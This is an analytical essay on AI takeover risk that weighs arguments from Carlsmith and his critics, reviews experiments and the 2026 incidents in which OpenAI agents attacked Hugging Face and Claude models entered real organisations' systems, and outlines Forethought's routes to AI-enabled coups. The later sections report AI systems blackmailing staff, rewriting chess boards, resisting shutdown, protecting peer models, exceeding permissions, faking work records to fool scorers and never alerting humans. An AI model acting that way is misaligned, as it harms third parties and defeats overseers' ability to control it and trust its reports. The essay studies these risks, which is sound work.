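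*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers the counting argument with a parody about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and nearly every function that gets the 992 examples right gets most of the others wrong. Networks do learn to add, although the counting argument implies that they should memorise their examples and fail on everything else. Ordinary training avoids the networks that fail on new data, even though they exist and often have weights close to those of networks that succeed. Researchers have produced such failing networks on purpose by rewarding a network for getting new data wrong.

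Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event has a 50 per cent chance.

Carlsmith had already conceded much of this. He warned that counting goals ignores how strongly training selects among them, and gave the example of 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. A training process that halved that ratio a hundred times would bring it down to one to one.

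Defenders of the worry can fairly reply that researchers had already found ways to avoid memorisation when Belrose and Pope wrote. Until they found them, it was reasonable to expect memorisation, and nobody has a comparable record of avoiding schemers. The parody is also weak in one respect, because good test results can't rule out a schemer. We know the network learned to add because it gets new problems right, but a schemer would get them right too, for as long as it thought it was being tested.

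Belrose and Pope rebut the counting argument on its own, but they need separate evidence to show that training disfavours schemers. They argue, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must switch from obedience to revolt on a subtle cue. This may be right, but it is a claim about how networks learn, and experiments will have to settle it. Their objection leaves Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimate for misalignment largely intact, because he based it on imperfect rewards and on how little anyone can see of a system's aims, rather than on a counting argument.

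### Competing habits in place of a goal

Belrose and Pope's deeper objection is that an AI may have no underlying goal. They think it learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people describe some of the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because it snaps in a way that usually gets it fed. Likewise, trainers need the system to behave correctly in the situations it will meet, and don't have to find the one correct goal in a vast space of possible goals.

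They imagine a hospital that uses a language model to write many plans for an operation, and a second program to choose the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The second program seems to give the system a goal. But however many plans it has to choose from, they don't expect it to pick one that involves blackmailing the managers, because it learned from records of ordinary operations. They expect it to pick a stupid plan, such as one that tells staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate.

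That would be bad for the patients, but it isn't a takeover. The example gives more reason to assign a low probability to the later premises than to the premise about misalignment.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that very capable systems will act only from habit. They argue that planning is a flexible way to solve new problems, so training that rewards success should tend to produce it, even if nobody programs it in. They add that habits can be dangerous even without planning, because training keeps the habits that work, and grabbing resources often works. They suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, some of them out of learned habit. They also cite the theorem of Turner and colleagues to show that habits of this kind are likely, so Thorstad's objections to the theorem apply to this part of their reply.

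They concede that systems which run on habits, or whose goals have a natural end, may pose a lower risk of takeover even if misaligned. But they don't think we should relax if every theory about AI goals turns out to be flawed. If an alien fleet able to enslave us were on its way, they argue, we would be in danger even if nobody could predict what it wanted. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because we train AI systems and nobody trains aliens. It works only to the extent that we can't tell from an AI's training what we have made.

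### Knowing what people mean

The optimists' main argument is that language models have already learned a great deal about human values, which once seemed the hardest thing to teach. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligent machine that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put a similar case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. When he asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. People who once worried that machines would take instructions too literally assumed that someone would have to write human values down as a formula, which no longer seems necessary.

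But a system can know what people want without wanting it too. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent won't make it try to win, even after it has learned what people mean by "good" and "right". Thorstad's test can't rule out this possibility either, because the model's answer shows only that it can recognise the right thing to say.

The chess program isn't a full reply to the optimists either, because its makers gave it the goal of losing, whereas developers train language models on human writing and then reward them for acting as people wish. A system that already has the concept of honesty should be easier to train to be honest than one that has to learn the concept from scratch. The problem arises when training rewards dishonest behavior. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that selecting hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot.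 But Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, warn that power-seeking often brings results that trainers reward, so punishing it wherever trainers notice it could teach a system to seek power discreetly.

Two Anthropic researchers have given different forecasts from fairly similar evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger thought that current models were mostly well aligned. He expected the hard parts to come later, when people have to supervise systems that understand the work better than they do, and when training on long real-world tasks may reward acquiring resources. In *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* (2026), Jan Leike gave more weight to how well existing methods had worked. He also thought that people might not need to align a superintelligence themselves if they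 could first align an AI good enough to help with alignment research. Both consider the problem unsolved, but they disagree about whether success with today's models will carry over to systems that people can't easily check.

Optimists complain that the pessimists never say what would prove them wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* says this of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that current training methods would produce alien minds that kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing their own goals. The complaint has some force, because if every well-behaved model could be scheming, good behaviour can never reassure anyone. Some versions of the worry are easier to test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that theirs would ultimately need extensive empirical evidence, and Hubinger's concerns involve kinds of training that researchers can study as companies adopt them.

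### Whether society could absorb the failures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the later premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect the same delay with AI, especially where mistakes could do serious harm and safety rules slow adoption. They also argue that capability alone doesn't give an AI system power. Somebody has to give it control of a bank or a power station, and it will usually have to perform well in less important jobs first. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before anybody trusted it with much.

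Since nobody can foresee every failure, Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to be resilient, meaning able to limit harm and recover when something goes wrong. They favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences at the places an attack would reach, such as email filters and computer networks. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, partly because this would create single points of failure and concentrate power.

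Carlsmith's premises allow for much of this. He gives a 35 per cent chance that the damage never reaches a trillion dollars, partly because he expects plenty of warnings first and strong incentives to avoid mistakes on that scale. If the damage does reach that level, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it stops short of permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment would be a far bigger failure, and the world might still act to prevent it. But a misaligned system with long-term aims has reason to behave well on less important jobs, and to keep doing so after release until a bid for power looks worth the risk. Warnings also help less if careful companies lose business to reckless ones. Resilience therefore seems a better answer to systems that fail openly than to those that wait before bidding for power.

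The argument also raises a difficulty for critics who want to move effort from alignment to preventing power concentration. If institutions adopt AI slowly and control it closely, a would-be dictator will also find it hard to replace soldiers and officials with machines. Anyone who uses Narayanan and Kapoor's view to dismiss AI takeover should therefore lower their estimate of the risk of human takeover too.

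### What forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and 80 experts to estimate various risks and try to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median estimates were 2.1 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among AI experts. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates.

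These figures aren't estimates of AI takeover. If AI systems took control and killed fewer than a tenth of humanity, the event would count as neither extinction nor catastrophe. Extinction by AI could also happen without a takeover, for example if a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen.

Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, later surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. This is close to Carlsmith's original total, but the survey question covered misuse as well as misalignment. Also, most people who build AI have no special training in forecasting.

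The forecasters in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress. They predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less about how soon dangerous systems will exist, but a weaker reason to distrust them about what those systems will do. In Carlsmith's calculation, certainty that people can build the systems by 2070 raises the total risk from about 5 per cent to 8, a factor of one and a half, whereas the experts' estimate of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. Faster progress could also matter because it leaves less time for alignment research and for institutions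 to adapt. But most of the gap probably comes from different views about whether capable AI would be hostile and whether people could stop it.

To judge what alignment research is worth, we also need to know how much higher the risk would be without it. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the danger. If forecasters reason in the same way, they already assume that somebody will do the research, so we can't use their low estimates to argue that nobody needs to.

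## What experiments and incidents show about AI acting against instructions

When Carlsmith gave his premise about misalignment a 40 per cent probability in 2021, the known examples of AI systems with the wrong aim were mostly small ones, like the flipped Lego brick. Researchers have since tested far more capable models in situations where disobeying instructions would help them finish a task. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests they were taking. This evidence matters most to critics who think misalignment is too unlikely to deserve much effort.

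### Blackmail, chess and loyalty to other models

In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, AI models acted as office assistants, each with an objective to pursue for a fictional company. The models found emails showing that an employee who might block the objective was having an affair. They sometimes used the affair to blackmail the employee, even when Anthropic added explicit warnings to the prompt.

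*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews this experiment and many like it. In one, researchers asked models to play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 per cent. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. In another experiment, a model managing a share portfolio under pressure from its boss traded on an insider tip, and sometimes lied about the trade when the boss asked.

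In a 2026 experiment on whether AI models would protect each other, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when their past interactions had been positive, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier found that models hardly ever schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was, and that businesses almost never write such prompts. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz team said its own prompts contained no such language.

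These rates are high, but they come from scenarios that researchers designed. How much we can infer from them about ordinary use depends on how much the design contributed to the results.

### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people thought that apes had learned to form sentences. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a long request for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

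Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes. In one often-retold story, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to try to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. People who retell it rarely mention that a researcher suggested the site and did the browsing for the model.

Many of the experiments also lack a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one well-known paper, researchers told a model to answer some questions wrongly, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but we would also expect it from a model that follows instructions. The chess researchers counted unexpected moves as possible hacks because a model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might simply have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the claim about o3, because it rewrote the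 board, which a model would not do by accident.

Critics also complain that the alarm often comes from the story around an experiment. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver when it learns that another is better, and nobody worries. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down may waver in the same way, but people cite the result as evidence of existential risk. In the blackmail experiment, the scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal, as the designers acknowledged in their supplementary materials.

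Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to break anyone's legs or doing so after the show. This is a good reason not to infer a model's lasting goals from one performance. But actors are harmless partly because their weapons are fake. A model that controls a real bank account can do real damage while playing a part, and it may not be able to tell that the situation has changed.

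The criticisms do the most damage to claims about how often models would misbehave if left alone, and much less to claims about what models can do. The question about apes was whether they had the ability at all, whereas nobody doubts that current models can write a blackmail note or tamper with a file. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

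### Why models resisted being shut down

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that several models would sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* used a similar test to find out why. The model had to run a command to get each problem. On the third problem, it learned that running the command again would shut it down before it could submit its answers. The study then varied what the model knew beforehand and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

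| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it submits its answers | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including trying to save work or submit answers early, so the 7 per cent figure doesn't mean that the model committed sabotage in the other 93 per cent of runs. In the second version, some failures were more serious, such as trying to disable the shutdown program.

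Google DeepMind concluded that the model was confused about which order came first and had shown no wish to survive. The threat of replacement should have brought out such a wish if the model had one. OpenAI's o3 and another of its models also followed the clearest instructions every time, in 500 runs each. But a thousand runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. That would matter for a system that people use millions of times a day, and the researchers expected that more runs might turn up exceptions.

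Palisade got less reassuring results in its own follow-up, which told models that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that the stricter wording mostly reduced resistance, but that xAI's Grok 4 resisted 97 per cent of the time, up from 93 per cent. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also found that wording made a large difference, across more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

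A commenter on Google DeepMind's write-up thought it had missed the point. He was worried about instrumental convergence, and he saw a model that avoids shutdown so it can finish its maths as an example of it. An explicit order can fix this case, he argued, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about the task at hand is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the test gave no evidence of the general tendency. The commenter answered that he had only ever meant reasoning about the task, and that a more capable model would notice that staying in control helps with more of its tasks.

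The researcher seems right about what the test shows, and the commenter seems right about why it might still matter. The assistant that forged a receipt for the elderly woman needed only a strong enough push to keep the accounts tidy, not a wish to survive. The experiments show that models will sometimes subvert a control to finish a task, at rates that depend heavily on wording. They don't show that any model has a stable desire for survival or power.

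### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model that can take many actions on its own, had to break into a target program through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

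The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and while looking they found a way to leave each other messages. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached private databases and code. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public already uses.

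Two of the three investigators work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They used AI to sort the records and looked at 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 had expressed interest in finding out how the test would be scored, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the sorting closely.

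The agents didn't need the attack, even to cheat. They had worked out the secret strings within hours of setting up the message board, but they believed a second program would read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such program, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings.

The August investigation found that agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their permissions, and then carried on. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." This makes it hard to believe what Fortune (2026) had suggested in July, that the models might not have thought of their actions as cheating. Fortune had quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

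Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious. Another blocked a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, although the break-in continued. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered telling a human about the hacking, and none did so.

The agents also made sacrifices for each other, which is hard to explain if each was only trying to raise its own score. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated to give it up, but agreed after others pressed. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents may have done this because the company had trained them to cooperate in certain situations. If so, they were applying a useful habit where nobody wanted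 it, much as Belrose and Pope would expect.

At least a fifth of the agents wrote about tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small fakes. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents did this to fool the automated scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting round automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people.

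These findings depend on what the agents wrote, and written reasoning can leave things out. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models often changed their answers because of a hint without mentioning it. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They caught it making mistakes, thought it tended to take the agents' side, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. The finding that agents seldom thought about deceiving people is therefore less certain than the message count or the break-in itself.

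### How OpenAI missed it

Better supervision would probably have stopped the attack. Agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems in late June and were already leaving messages for each other there. OpenAI paused some of its tests in early July, dealt with the weakness and restarted them on 7 July. The message board behind the attack was running by the end of 8 July.

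*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) described several other warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reported that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the models had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks while running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the monitoring it uses on released products would have detected the attack. But CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reported that OpenAI had concluded alignment failed as much as security did, and that the behaviour had first emerged more than two months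 before the break-in.

### Three Claude models outside their test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusions.

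The circumstances were quite different from those at OpenAI. Anthropic had set the models a hacking exercise and told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the exercise, the models did have access. They didn't need to break out of anything, and had some reason to treat whatever they came across as part of the exercise.

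The models' responses to signs that the targets were real are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs, it worked out that the company's systems were real but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. It had at first reasoned correctly that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The third model, an internal one newer than the other two, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

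Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That conclusion is convenient for the company, but it fits the internal model fairly well. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model had already noticed its belief was false, so the belief can't fully excuse what it did. Mythos 5 is somewhere in between, because it reasoned from an inconvenient fact to a convenient one and never went back to check, and a person who did that would usually get some of the blame.

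Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but noted that three incidents in different settings are not a controlled comparison. METR was due to review the records independently.

### Warning shot or security lapse

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get. On this view, the risk is no longer speculative, because AI systems have pursued an aim that nobody gave them, disobeyed instructions they understood, and harmed a real company.

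Confusion over instructions explains much of the shutdown result but little of what these agents did. ExploitGym's instructions limited the agents to the intended flaw, and they spent days trying to get round that rule. They also collected access because it was generally useful, as instrumental convergence would predict. Investigators examined the motives of 100 agents and found that 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared computing systems. On 13 July agents again gained administrator access inside OpenAI, and the investigators don't know whether or how they used it. Thorstad had argued that an agent needn't seek power just because power would help it, but these agents did seek it, at least on a small scale.

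Someone replying to Cotra suggested that the problem might be simpler, with the system "trying very hard to complete the task". On this reading, developers gave very persistent programs impossible problems, turned off the usual safeguards and ignored the alarms, and the programs looked for ways to get a better score. The investigators' analysis listed seven motives, and lasting control over anyone was not among them, although 21 of the 100 agents expressed some interest in helping or strengthening the group. The agent that had coordinated much of the cheating seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once it found nothing there that would help with the test.

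Much of this is compatible with what Cotra says. Poor security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried to, and better security would not have changed their aims. They were plainly misaligned in the sense used here. The second reading is more persuasive about future risk, because getting from cheating on a test to disempowering humanity requires a further argument. The agents' aims lasted only as long as the test, and they had no reason to think about what would happen afterwards.

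The incidents are mostly evidence about Carlsmith's misalignment premise, that it is hard to build a system that won't seek power in unintended ways. They are weaker evidence about whether companies would release systems that do, since OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. They are also weaker evidence about whether the damage would grow until nearly everyone lost power. If the incidents led someone to raise the misalignment premise from 40 to 60 per cent and leave the others alone, their estimate of the total risk would rise from 5.1 to 7.7 per cent. That is a substantial increase, but someone who thought the later premises very unlikely would still estimate a low total risk.

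### Whether failures would add up to a plan

A system that takes power has to keep pushing in one direction for a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in that way or more haphazardly. The lead author did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic. The team ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its errors in two:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

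Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show the same pattern. The team calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when none is.

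Researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the less coherent it was, meaning that a larger share of its error came from variance between attempts. This held even among attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because hard questions take longer. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but often less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

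Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a mistaken goal. If they are right, AI takeover is less likely than the argument from instrumental convergence suggests, because a system that changes direction whenever it thinks for longer is badly suited to seizing power.

However, the measure is only loosely connected to goals. If a model passes a programming test with probability *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 − *p*, so its incoherence, the variance's share of that total, is *p*. A model too weak ever to pass the test therefore counts as perfectly coherent, though it isn't pursuing any goal. A model that randomly sabotages one run in a hundred and does the other 99 properly counts as 99 per cent incoherent, however purposeful the sabotage is.

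In the tasks Hägele and colleagues studied, the right answer was what the developers wanted. They make an exception for cases where training rewards the wrong thing. There, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a better model would more reliably pursue whatever the training rewarded. The agents at OpenAI, which pursued a passing score by whatever means worked, look like such a case. Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals more important relative to other alignment research.

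Agents in the July attack crashed their own runs, raised false alarms and overwrote each other's work, and many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them. Yet the group kept to one aim for days. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many attempts reduces variance, and they expect other kinds of error correction to do the same. The agents on the message board corrected errors in a crude way, by repeating one another's experiments and rejecting theories that failed. Results for a model working alone may therefore understate how coherent a large group can be.

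### Evidence that would separate the readings

One useful experiment would test how agents behave once they have no score left to earn. Google DeepMind's models all complied with shutdown after they had submitted their answers, which suggests that they had no further reason to keep running. Researchers could run the same test on long-running agents that have already gained access to other systems. If the agents give up or ignore that access once they have passed, that would support the second reading. If they keep or hide it in case it proves useful for later tasks, Cotra's worry would look much better founded. The July attack can't settle this. Most of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external shut them down before they could submit their work.

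Researchers could also find out how far the agents would have gone. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The inquiry at OpenAI didn't cover this. One agent's refusal to send a deceptive email suggests that some limits held, but it was a single decision during a break-in that hardly any of the other agents refused to join.

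Repeating the situation from the same starting point would show whether agents consistently arrive at attacks of this kind. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part, but each joined after seeing others do so, so their behaviour is closer to one observation than to 533. Starting agents alone, with the same impossible task and no message board, would give a much better estimate of how consistent the tendency is. Some should instead be given solvable tasks, to provide the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues find missing from so much of this research.

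METR also wants to know whether developers can trace such behaviour to particular training runs, and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. If a few faulty exercises taught the agents to cheat, correcting them might be enough. But if the behaviour returns whenever training rewards success on long and difficult tasks, the problem will be much harder to avoid, because companies have strong reasons to want systems that succeed at such tasks.

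## How people could use AI to seize power

A would-be dictator needs many capable AI systems that do what he tells them, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which disobeyed the people who ran them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar work out what he could do with such systems. They consider AI that beats top human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and persuasion, and that can also run robots. In April 2025 they thought existing systems fell far short of this. AI has improved a great deal since, most visibly at hacking, but no army can yet replace its soldiers with machines.

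### The people a ruler needs

Anyone trying to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decrees, and most other people to keep going to work. All of them can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. Forethought argues that this dependence spreads power through society even under a dictator. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

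The political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which officers decide what to do largely by guessing what other officers will do. A tiny force can win if everyone else believes it has already won. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out the coup of 1981. It also mentions the 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, though French troops restored him within days. Each of these small groups needed many other armed people to stand aside.

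AI could replace the people whose help is needed to seize power, and make it harder for anyone else to intervene. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and some of them passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. An AI workforce that obeyed one person would have no such leaks. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading project could run one to ten billion copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Since the copies wouldn't sleep or take weekends off, they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that AI will reach that efficiency, which is far from certain. It also covers only mental work, and physical tasks such as holding a bridge would require robots and factories too.

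### Systems openly loyal to a leader

The most direct route to seizing power is for an institution to replace its staff with AI systems that put one person's orders first. The leader need not be planning a coup at the time. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to want military robots to obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots in a hurry. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots later follow some illegal orders.

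Telling the robots to follow the law is only a partial answer, because in a constitutional crisis people disagree about what the law is. A robot that accepts the opinion of the president's lawyers may help him dissolve parliament, while one that relies on its own opinion may turn on a legitimate government. Forethought considers having a committee settle unclear cases, but systems that always deferred to the committee would let it stage a coup.

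Dividing control seems more promising. Forethought suggests having different officers each command a small group of robots, or requiring several people to approve an order to a large group, with a court able to veto it. It also proposes an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens within their own country, so that only human troops could put down a rebellion.

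Loyal AI systems can help a leader even without robots. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent's taxes and leave his friends alone. He could also use AI to replace officials who might refuse his orders, including those at an electoral commission.

Much of this would happen in public, so opponents would have time to object. Crises and competition between armies would shorten that time. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. But a robot force that can hold a capital would require much more than one such weapon.

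### Secret loyalties

The elderly woman's assistant would have a secret loyalty if her nephew had arranged for it to work for him while appearing to take her orders. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a real case that comes close to this.

In July 2025, Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, this wasn't a secret loyalty in the strict sense, because nobody had planted it. But a widely used model was still deferring to its owner's opinions without its users' agreement.

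Foreign states, employees and the heads of AI companies might all want to plant a loyalty in an AI. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a foreign state risks diplomatic trouble and perhaps sanctions, while an employee risks prison. The employees it describes act out of ideology or a personal grievance, or because a foreign power recruited them. Forethought worries more about the heads of AI companies, who might act out of ambition and already control the staff who would otherwise catch them.

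Auditors can look for a planted loyalty in the finished model or in its training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box tests of small open models mostly missed such a loyalty, while checks of the training data detected it. Those checks help only if auditors can see the data. An executive who had planted a loyalty would have good reason to withhold it, and could cite trade secrets.

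*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure can deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones need technical defences. It also points out that secret loyalties are in one way easier to search for than accidental misalignment, because a secret loyalty has a limited number of plausible beneficiaries, while a misaligned model could have almost any goal. Auditors could test whether a model treats a particular company, government or executive better than similar ones.

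### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A few people could become dangerous by having much better AI than everyone else, even if no army or ministry used AI. Forethought expects this partly because the number of leading projects may shrink. Training costs keep rising, a project that automates its own research could pull far ahead, and a government might merge the companies for national security.

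Access could narrow inside each project too. The better a system is at hacking or weapons design, the stronger the reasons to restrict most employees' access to it. But the chief executive may be able to get an exemption from these restrictions, and a head of state could demand access on security grounds. Once AI does the research, the company no longer needs the human researchers who worked with its best models every day. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If progress became much faster, a few months could be an enormous lead.

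A group with such a lead could hack the robots an army already had. This would be more feasible if AI from a single project had designed most of them, because they would probably share the same flaws. The group could also deceive the officers of a human army. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Singh's account of coups explains why this might work even if hardly anyone supported the plotters.

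Forethought also imagines a company secretly building its own army of small drones. This seems the least likely possibility, because factories need land, electricity and suppliers, and other people would notice them. To get around this, Forethought assumes the company already has a vast robot industry, but that would alarm any attentive government.

### From a training run to a seized capital

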